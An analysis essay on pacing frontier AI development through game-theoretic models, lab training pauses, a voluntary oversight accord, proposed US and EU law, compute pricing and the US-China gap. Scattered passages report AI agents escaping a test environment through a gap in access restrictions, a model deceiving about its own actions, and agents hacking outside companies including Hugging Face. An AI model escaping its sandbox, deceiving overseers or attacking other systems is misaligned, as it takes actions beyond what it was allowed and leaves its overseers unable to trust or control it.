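The deal the firms prefer is not necessarily the safest one. Under conditions that the example meets, there is an equilibrium in which the two firms take turns racing above the line and both earn more than they would by pacing.

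### What secrecy does

Labs keep their newest models to themselves for months, so rivals can't see how fast they are going. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model and releasing it, and assume rivals learn of the model only on release. A firm that has agreed to pace itself can then race unseen during the delay. If the delay is a year, the firm ends up half a unit ahead. It keeps that lead even if its rival races from then on, because neither can exceed the maximum speed. In the example, its profits until disaster struck would be 19% higher than in a level race.

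In the model, pacing remains an equilibrium with a delay of up to about 21 months if the hazard is 5%, but only up to four and a half months if it is 3%. Joint racing is also an equilibrium at every level of risk, however long the delay. If a company's rival is racing level with it, slowing down reduces the company's profit without making anyone safer, because the rival's system is above the line anyway.

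In Armstrong and colleagues' model, openness usually led teams to take more risks, but each team chose its safety level once and couldn't react to its rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival sprint can sprint too, which makes sprinting less attractive. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their unreleased progress, for instance through embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with access like an employee's.

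### From a statement to pauses

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that later had 1,386 signatures. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace that progress, but they didn't ask any company to slow down.

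John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge could matter a great deal in the middle region of the model, where each firm's best choice depends on what it believes about the other. But employees' signatures are weak evidence of what their companies will do, even when the chief executive also signs.

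Amodei went further in September. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Today's models can deceive and launch cyberattacks, and he believes that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument implies that the safety line now rises fast enough to be worth waiting for. This conflicts with the model's assumption that the line rises at the same speed however capable AI systems are.

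His plan began with embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to accept regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes him as saying that companies should start setting standards together while legislation is under way, and that evaluators would make those standards verifiable.

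Altman agreed and said OpenAI would accept evaluators too. According to Business Today's *2026 public debut*, he also indicated that the major developers might soon reach a joint agreement to slow down. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk endorsed the call but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would be the worst case for the firms Fudenberg and Koh describe, since they would race in private and it would take longer for anyone to see it.

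It might not be safe either. Their extension assumes a model poses no danger until it is released, but *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) traces OpenAI's first slowdown to an unreleased model that escaped its test environment.

That slowdown came in August, when OpenAI stopped one type of training on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) reports that the company also began monitoring its agents more closely during training, which added about 20% to the computing power they used. Altman still expected to release new models soon.

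In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. An agent working on a search task had found a gap in the company's restrictions on internet access and used it to question a public chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Astra was more deceptive about its own actions than its predecessor and did worse on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want.

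On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the early training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Mathur also notes that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up half of its lead.

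Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). For a lab that trains one such model every three months, this would lengthen each cycle by at most 15%, and by less if older models continued the research during the wait. If AI research sped up until a new model arrived every month, the same wait could lengthen each cycle by almost half. The rule therefore slows development only slightly now but would slow it more as recursive self-improvement takes hold, which is when Amodei most wants a speed limit.

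### Are these pauses pacing?

All of these pauses had drawbacks for the companies. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", and OpenAI was well behind Anthropic in sales when it stopped training. But a firm can have purely self-interested reasons to pause. A model that deceives its users is a bad product, and a lab with poor security may have its most valuable secrets stolen. OpenAI's pauses also followed accidents. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), *The New York Times* reported in September that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

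Outsiders can't easily tell a safety pause from a commercial one. 刘 quotes sceptics who suspected that labs would learn to blame safety when a training run had gone badly. This matters for cooperation as well as public trust, since a rival that can't verify a pause has little reason to pause too. Neither company stopped competing. Eadicicco notes that Anthropic kept releasing new models, including updates to its best ones, in the months before its announcement.

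The pacing strategy also needs a threat, because a firm holds back partly to avoid setting off a race. Neither company has said that it will go slowly only as long as the other does. Anthropic's conditional promise to match its competitors' safeguards comes closest. OpenAI complained in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. The pauses seem to be evidence that labs will make sacrifices for some caution, and possibly a first step towards pacing, but not proof that the labs have settled into it.

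### The Accord

President Trump rejected a slowdown, but on 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of its text, which sets out four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking.
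- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and it has no penalties and no limit on the speed of AI development. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or standard method of testing, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start".

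The Accord may well catch some accidents, but it does little for pacing because the auditors report to each company's own board, so rivals learn nothing about how fast the company is going. Embedded evaluators could do more if they published what they found, but Mowshowitz points out that the labs haven't given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect intellectual property. The details that would show whether a lab is keeping to its promised pace are often the ones that would help a competitor catch up. An evaluator could avoid this problem by telling rivals only whether the lab was keeping its promise, if everyone had agreed on how to measure the pace.

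### Where is the line?

On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how intelligent AI systems can become relative to people. They argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that even a well-behaved system could slip beyond human control if it were too clever for anyone to understand. The limits would rise as people became more confident in their safeguards, and developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

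This is close to pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's sense, with a line that rises as safety improves. The firms in their model always know exactly where the line is and how far above it they are, but real labs have no agreed way to measure either. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

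OpenAI's best candidate for measuring capability is perplexity, which its chief scientist had proposed eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is, on average, when it predicts the next piece of a text, so a lower score is better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities mostly emerge as models get better at prediction, so a limit on perplexity would hold back abilities that nobody had thought to test for. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that the logarithm of OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 as skills in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared.

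Pachocki himself listed several weaknesses, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Labs test on different texts, so their scores aren't comparable. The score doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It also ignores gains made after the first stage of training, including those from letting a model reason at length before it answers, so a limit on perplexity in 2024 would not have stopped o1, OpenAI's first model of this kind. Nobody knows the lowest possible score. Near that minimum, small improvements in perplexity would bring larger jumps in intelligence, so the measure would be hardest to use when the stakes are highest.

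*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than counting computing power, since much of the recent acceleration comes from using the same computing power more efficiently. Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date, but he did publish OpenAI's own scores, which show competitors where the company stands. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, publishing them could be a mistake, but when firms can react to each other, such disclosure makes pacing easier to sustain.

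### The race to the top

Amodei has a different theory of how one company can make its rivals safer, which he calls a race to the top. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a careful company publishes its safety techniques and others copy them. Its practices also attract good staff, so competitors adopt them to keep up in hiring. Its published risk analyses help the public judge the whole industry. Amodei asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few people have done so.

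Amodei also admits that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but accelerates the field, as OpenAI did by releasing o1. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's rivals are now racing towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that the safety gains aren't worth it if even the best practices are far from adequate. Amodei concedes that a company can still influence others from second place, though less strongly.

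In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, Anthropic's published safety work makes the line rise faster, which favours pacing, but its better models also push the frontier up. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Embedded evaluators are the best recent evidence for Amodei's theory, since OpenAI promised to accept them as soon as Anthropic had. But evaluators don't slow a lab down much, and competition was part of the reason Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training in February. Competition for hires also puts little pressure on labs to adopt practices that candidates can't see. The 14-day rule will be a harder test of the theory, because a company that copies it will have to give up some speed.

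### How well do the labs fit the model?

The model has two firms, which is a reasonable approximation if, as Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and others will struggle to catch up. But the more labs there are near the frontier, the more of them have to cooperate. A pacing leader stops and lets its rival catch up, trusting that the rival will then slow down too. If Google or xAI also caught up and kept going, the wait would have achieved nothing, and Musk has already said that research is unlikely to slow.

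Every disaster in the model ends both firms' profits. A catastrophe large enough to threaten the whole industry would do that, but smaller accidents do not. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and sales at OpenAI and Anthropic grew by almost half in the following quarter. A chief executive could easily conclude that accidents won't do much harm to the business.

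That growth also makes pacing more expensive. In the invented example, two racing firms raised each other's profits by only 5% a year, so joint pacing paid at any hazard above 2.5%. If racing raised both firms' profits by half each year, the threshold would be 20%. Growth that fast can't last, and the model only works with it if investors discount the future by more than 40% a year. But even a few years of it would make the firms less willing to slow down together.

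The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also count only their own lost profits, so the level of risk at which they would slow down depends on what they expect to earn, not on how many people a disaster would kill. If they cared about the harm to everyone else, they would slow down at a lower level of risk.

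## What can national law change?

The law can set a common rule that every competitor must follow, whatever each expects to earn or thinks its rivals will do. For example, one of two evenly matched labs might be able to raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60% by skipping a safety test. If the law requires both labs to run the test, each still has a 50% chance, so neither falls behind by being cautious.

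Some government actions restrain only one company. In June 2026 Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, while its competitors carried on. Eight states suing OpenAI want a court to stop it testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. Measures like these may deter carelessness, but they don't slow the race, because the other labs keep going.

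### Four things a law can act on

| What the law changes | Instruments | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Waiting periods, limits on compute, bans | Defining and measuring what counts as too fast |
| Safety effort | Tests, audits, embedded evaluators | Labs may use better safety to go faster |
| Cost | Liability, compute prices, subsidies | The largest harms exceed what any company can pay |
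| Prize | Taxes on the winner, sharing with the losers | Fame, influence and military power are hard to tax |

Most existing rules and proposals act on safety effort, although a safety quota achieved little in Gan's model without a common limit on speed.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, gives a detailed summary of them:

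1. Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. The government can block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who work for the government or for licensed private organisations, much as supervisors do inside large banks.
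4. After building a significantly more capable model, a company waits before using it to improve later ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it.
5. An agency sets thresholds of capability, with safety and security requirements for each, and blocks models that pass a threshold without meeting them, even if they pose no imminent danger.

The first three affect safety effort, and the last two affect speed. Anthropic's own wait is much shorter, at 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

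A simple calculation shows how much the length matters. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and progress is proportional to the capability of the model doing it. A wait means that this model is always somewhat out of date. If capability would double every T days without a wait, then with a wait of w days it doubles every T′ days, where

T′ = T × 2^(w / T′)

| Doubling time with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
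|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 375 days | 405 days | 423 days |
| 30 days | 39 days | 60 days | 72 days |
| 7 days | 14 days | 29 days | 37 days |

If capability would otherwise double every week, a 60-day wait slows progress about fourfold, and a 14-day wait slows it only twofold. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

A 60-day wait would also make leading less valuable. If capability would otherwise double every month, a six-month lead would leave the leader's system 8 times as capable as its follower's instead of 64 times. A rule that applies to every developer can therefore weaken the motive to race without changing who leads.

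The calculation leaves out chip shortages and human researchers, both of which would make the wait matter less. The rule would also be easy to evade without good definitions, because a lab could improve its models in steps too small to count as "significantly more capable". Amodei would probably allow narrow exceptions for safety work, some of which also makes models more capable. The fourth principle depends on the third, because a lab would break this rule in private and someone inside the company has to see which model is doing the research.

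The fifth principle is close to the safety line in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Amodei prefers it to a cap on compute, which is easier to check but wouldn't stop advances that come from better methods. Blocking models by capability would stop them, if the labs and the agency could agree on how to measure capability.

Mowshowitz doubts that the first two principles would change much. The major labs already test their models, and he sees no way to write a rule for risk reports that an unwilling company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy California's law but works from another. Others think the whole plan is too weak. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence. Amodei rejects even a pause, partly because he believes companies can build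 AI safely.

### What the United States and the European Union have now

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI. According to an October 2026 analysis on the legal site Lawfare, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. In practice the government has gone further, as Anthropic found that month. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a new Senate bill requiring approval before each release would in effect make the administration's current approach official.

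Congress began with a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, also from June. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it would mainly require frontier developers to disclose information about their models, submit to outside audits and not retaliate against whistleblowers. In July the draft's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, and the Democrat Lori Trahan turned its core into the FRONTIER Act. The new bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, including its use inside the company, on finding an imminent risk of catastrophe. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, welcomes the suspension power. But the bill gives the new office no money and no power to demand documents.

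*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, puts the penalty for defying a suspension at up to $10 million per violation per day. Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 came to about $184 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation would be about 5% of its revenue. A lab that thought a two-month head start was worth billions could choose to defy the suspension and pay $600 million in fines. The bill's criminal penalties for wilful violations would probably worry executives more.

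The EU's AI Act is already law and applies to any company that sells its models in Europe, wherever it is based. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual sales, which for Anthropic would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter sales rate. The National Law Review reported that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

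| | Status | Safety effort | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | In force, voluntary | Government access before release | No written limit |
| Great American AI Act | Draft | Disclosure and audits | No limit |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Introduced | Audits, incident reports within 72 hours | Emergency suspension only |
| EU AI Act | In force | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | No limit |
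| Amodei's principles | Proposal | Testing, audits, embedded evaluators | 60- to 90-day wait, capability thresholds |

None of the official measures limits the ordinary pace of development. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act comes closer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it adds disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. The revision would also leave stricter state laws in force, which disappointed technology companies that wanted a single national rulebook. Labs could still face a common rule, since a strict Californian law binds every lab that does business in California.

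Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But Trump favours "self-policing", as he calls it in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and he can veto bills. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a bill would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks a strong bill would struggle to get that many. He sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as requiring labs to protect their models from theft, and for provisions attached to bills that Congress has to pass.

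### Does regulation protect the leader?

David Sacks, who now chairs the president's council of science advisers, calls Anthropic's campaign regulatory capture, meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him in August calling an earlier plan to test models before release a "DMV for AI", after the American motor-vehicle offices known for their queues. He predicted that the plan would slow everyone down and let China win.

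The queue is a serious objection because it may not delay every lab equally, as a common rule would. If one lab's approval takes three weeks and another's takes three months, the regulator has changed their ranking, and companies will compete for its favour. A fixed waiting period avoids this problem, but Amodei's second and fifth principles don't unless the agency has enough staff and firm deadlines.

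Sacks also objects to the 10^25 threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his October warning about a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The bill used that threshold to define frontier models, and he thinks it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Today's frontier models take about 10^27 calculations to train, according to a critic quoted by Hot Air, which is about 100 times the threshold.

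The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this problem by setting its threshold at 10^26 calculations and reserving its heaviest duties for the roughly five companies with billions of dollars in revenue and spending. But a lower threshold has some merit. If better software keeps doubling the effective power of compute every six months, a model trained with 10^25 calculations in about 2030 will match one trained with 10^27 today. A low threshold would then catch start-ups, as Sacks says, but those start-ups could build the systems that now frighten the labs. Thresholds based on capability or spending require less guesswork about the future.

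The rest of Anthropic's draft gives stronger evidence of capture. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Evaluators could certify themselves and be paid by the labs they checked. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price, which is much what New York's garages did with exhaust tests.

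Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft was an early translation of the company's ideas, that its thresholds came from Californian law, and that the company was looking for ways to stop labs from seeking out lenient evaluators. In his response, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz argues that the attack on Hugging Face would have fallen below these thresholds. He wants the government to be able to halt a model before arguing the case in court, since some AI accidents would be irreversible.

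Even evaluators that are separate from AI companies may not look independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* notes that METR takes no money from AI companies, but one of its funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Anthropic is also paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. Publicly funding evaluators and having an agency assign them to companies would remove most of this problem.

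If the industry shouldn't police itself, as Karpf argues, outsiders should write the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups agreed in a September letter to the Senate (ARI (2026)), asking for standards set by the government, "not AI companies". The companies' best reply is that they know more than officials do about how their systems fail. That is a reason for Congress to question them closely, but not to let them write the bill. The October draft suggests that letting them do so leads to weaker rules, since it was weaker than the bill Congress already had.

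Amodei's November principles fit the suspicion less well, because outsiders would enforce them, they would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals, and the wait they propose would shrink a leader's advantage. But publishing an essay takes less commitment than backing a bill, so what Anthropic's lobbyists ask for in 2027 will be a better test.

### Antitrust

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that restrict competition, and an agreement to improve products more slowly could look like one. Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support, according to The Indian Express. Sacks accused him of wanting to suspend the law so that he could form a cartel. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI, which he regards as a duopoly, to "go ahead and pace the frontier", according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*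 (2026).

If Sacks's advice is that each lab should slow down alone, Gan's model suggests that one lab's restraint achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. If he means that the two labs should agree to slow down, as he also says, they might need an exemption to do so.

Fear of an antitrust exemption is also reasonable, because executives who meet to discuss how fast to release models could easily end up discussing prices, and the exemption might hide it. Congress could limit the exemption to safety standards and pace, and require an official to attend the meetings. A law that limited the pace itself would avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with one another.

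A speed limit could still have some of the effects of a cartel. If new models arrived more slowly, prices would also fall more slowly, and the labs might earn more at their customers' expense. That gives the public a claim on some of the extra profit.

### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, so it bears some of the risk that would otherwise fall on others. Sacks argues that the threat of lawsuits already gives labs reason to slow down, and that unreliable models lose customers anyway. Amodei wants to keep existing liability but thinks it isn't enough. Mowshowitz quotes his view that complying with AI regulation shouldn't protect a company that failed to take reasonable care.

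Liability law can't make a company's owners lose more than the company is worth. Suppose a lab worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value when it went public, runs a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the owners' expected loss is at most $15 billion, so they will take too little care. In a catastrophe that killed everyone, there would be no courts to award damages. Liability works better for harms in the hundreds of billions of dollars, such as the damage Amodei fears from agents that take over large numbers of computers.

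The Great American AI Act would have made auditors immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Obernolte's office. Immunity would make it easier to find firms willing to audit a frontier lab, but it would also give auditors less reason to be strict.

### The price of compute

Governments also affect the race by changing the cost of compute. Faster approval of data centres lowers the cost for every lab, while a tax on chips would raise it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, worked out in theory when more expensive compute makes a race safer.

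Each developer in their model buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's share of total performance is its chance of winning. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are

safety odds = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

A and B are constants. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical developers, a higher price for everyone improves safety if and only if

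θ > α / β

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a developer has an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster (odds of 4 to 1). When the price of compute rises, the developer buys half as much and divides it in the same proportions. If θ is 1.5, its chance of avoiding a disaster rises to about 83%, because its system is less capable and therefore much easier to control. If θ is 0.5, the chance falls to about 77%, because the loss of safety work matters more than the drop in capability.

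Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite 2022 research in which, as language models grew, their harmlessness and helpfulness improved at similar rates, but those models were chatbots, not agents that can attack other companies. A government that speeds up data centres is in effect betting that θ is low.

Subsidizing a single developer can reduce or increase the risk of disaster, depending on the size of the subsidy. A large enough subsidy makes disaster almost impossible, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend freely on safety. A modest subsidy can increase the risk, because the favoured developer puts much of the money into performance and its rivals may cut corners to keep up. A subsidy often reduces safety even when it goes to a developer that is somewhat more careful than its rivals.

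The case for one very large subsidy also depends on the winner gaining nothing from going faster once it has no competition. A lab that wanted superintelligence for its own sake would keep hurrying. The policy would also concentrate power in one company. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by computer on many sets of values but did not prove them.

### Taxing the prize

Lawmakers from both parties have proposed heavy taxes on AI companies, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Such taxes are usually meant mainly to raise money, but they could also make leading the AI race less attractive.

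The lab in the earlier example values a safety test at 15 but skips it, because skipping is worth 0.1 × (100 + 100), or 20. If the government takes 30 from the winner, skipping is worth 0.1 × (70 + 100), or 17, and the lab still skips the test. If the government gives those 30 to the loser, skipping is worth 0.1 × (70 + 70), or 14, and the lab runs the test. Sharing works better than taxing because it reduces the loser's loss as well as the winner's gain.

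Paying losers would draw more companies into the race. Licensing the leader's best model to its rivals at a regulated price might serve the same purpose with less waste, but it would also spread any dangerous abilities the model had.

### Deregulating to win

The Trump administration has mostly done the opposite, removing rules so that American companies can move faster. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and tests its three promises of a lasting lead, faster innovation and greater security.

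Abiri argues that a lead gained through deregulation wouldn't last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Those figures predate the acceleration of 2026. In Sytsma's model, a short head start could become permanent if AI research compounds. Rapid catch-up also weakens the case for American regulation, because dangerous abilities that spread within months will reach countries where American rules don't apply.

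Abiri reports that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and cites a review of environmental regulation that found its effects on competitiveness were generally small. This is fairly persuasive for tests, audits and incident reports, which cost little compared with training a frontier model. But a limit on the pace of AI development can't have such small effects, because its purpose is to slow companies down. Its supporters have to argue that the benefits of delay outweigh the drawbacks.

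The promise of security is the weakest of the three. Weaker safeguards at home make it easier for hostile groups to use American models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and in July 2026 an American lab's agents attacked another company with no hostile group involved. Deregulation can also lose the country its lead by leaving models easier to steal. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing the weights of American models. A lab bases its security spending on how much it would lose from a theft, but the country would lose much more, so a government that wants to win the race has its own reason to regulate.

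## Would slowing American labs give China the lead?

Congress could slow American labs but not Chinese ones, and many people think that is reason enough not to do it. American models are only months ahead. If a slowdown delayed American labs by longer than that, Chinese labs would pass them, and the world would get the same dangerous technology at about the same time, but from developers who answer to an authoritarian government. If each advance in AI speeds up the next, the new leader might keep its lead for good. The slowdown would have made nobody safer, and the United States would have lost whatever benefits come from leading.

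80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks as saying that America was six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". Some people who want to slow down accept this reasoning. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by GovAI's Zilan Qian, quotes Amodei's view that pacing is "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". Amodei therefore wants that lead to be as large as possible.

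The LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the size of the American lead matters less than what would happen to it if American labs slowed. China's own chips, researchers and data would keep improving its models. But some of its progress comes from American models and ideas, and a slowdown would leave it fewer of those to use.

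### How far behind Chinese models are

On an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for open-weight models in July 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV. The gap may since have started to grow again. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that it could reach nine months.

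Developers' own tests can make a model look closer to the frontier than outside assessments do. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it published results on 35 tests, and K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). A joint American and British government assessment, cited in an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, put K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

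Release dates also understate the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models private for months while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. A December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk of how pacing would affect Chinese AI adds two months to the lead to account for this, based on its author's personal estimate.

A lead of the same length can also mean a larger gap in capability than before. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* cites a British government assessment that frontier capabilities now double every four months instead of every eight. At the new rate, a model seven months ahead is about 3.4 times as capable as its rival, up from about 1.8 times at the old rate.

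### Why the gap isn't larger

The leading American labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese labs, even counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that this should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. It also estimates that Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months by training on the outputs of American models. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, roughly what Epoch AI measures.

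A sixteenfold compute advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. Recovering 6.5 months is therefore like having four times as many chips.

This estimate depends heavily on the sixteenfold compute ratio between labs. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that gives the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of about five. By the same rule, a fivefold advantage would produce a lead of less than eight months, leaving almost nothing to attribute to copying. The ratio between labs is probably the better guide, because national totals include chips that never train a frontier model, but nobody knows precisely how much copying contributes.

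Epoch AI guesses in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that training on a rival's outputs makes compute go several times as far but doesn't make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage, which weakly supports IFP's position. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026), Sokhansanj wants policymakers to ask how much copying contributes before they add restrictions. Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from copying.

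### How drafting works

In cycling, drafting means riding close behind the leader to save energy. ChinaTalk uses the word for everything a follower gains from a leader's advances, whether they are published, for sale, copied or stolen.

The most discussed channel is distillation, in which a lab sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American firms now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model experiments until it finds solutions that work. A lab that distills gets the solutions without most of the experiments, which saves much of that compute. In one study, a small DeepSeek model raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

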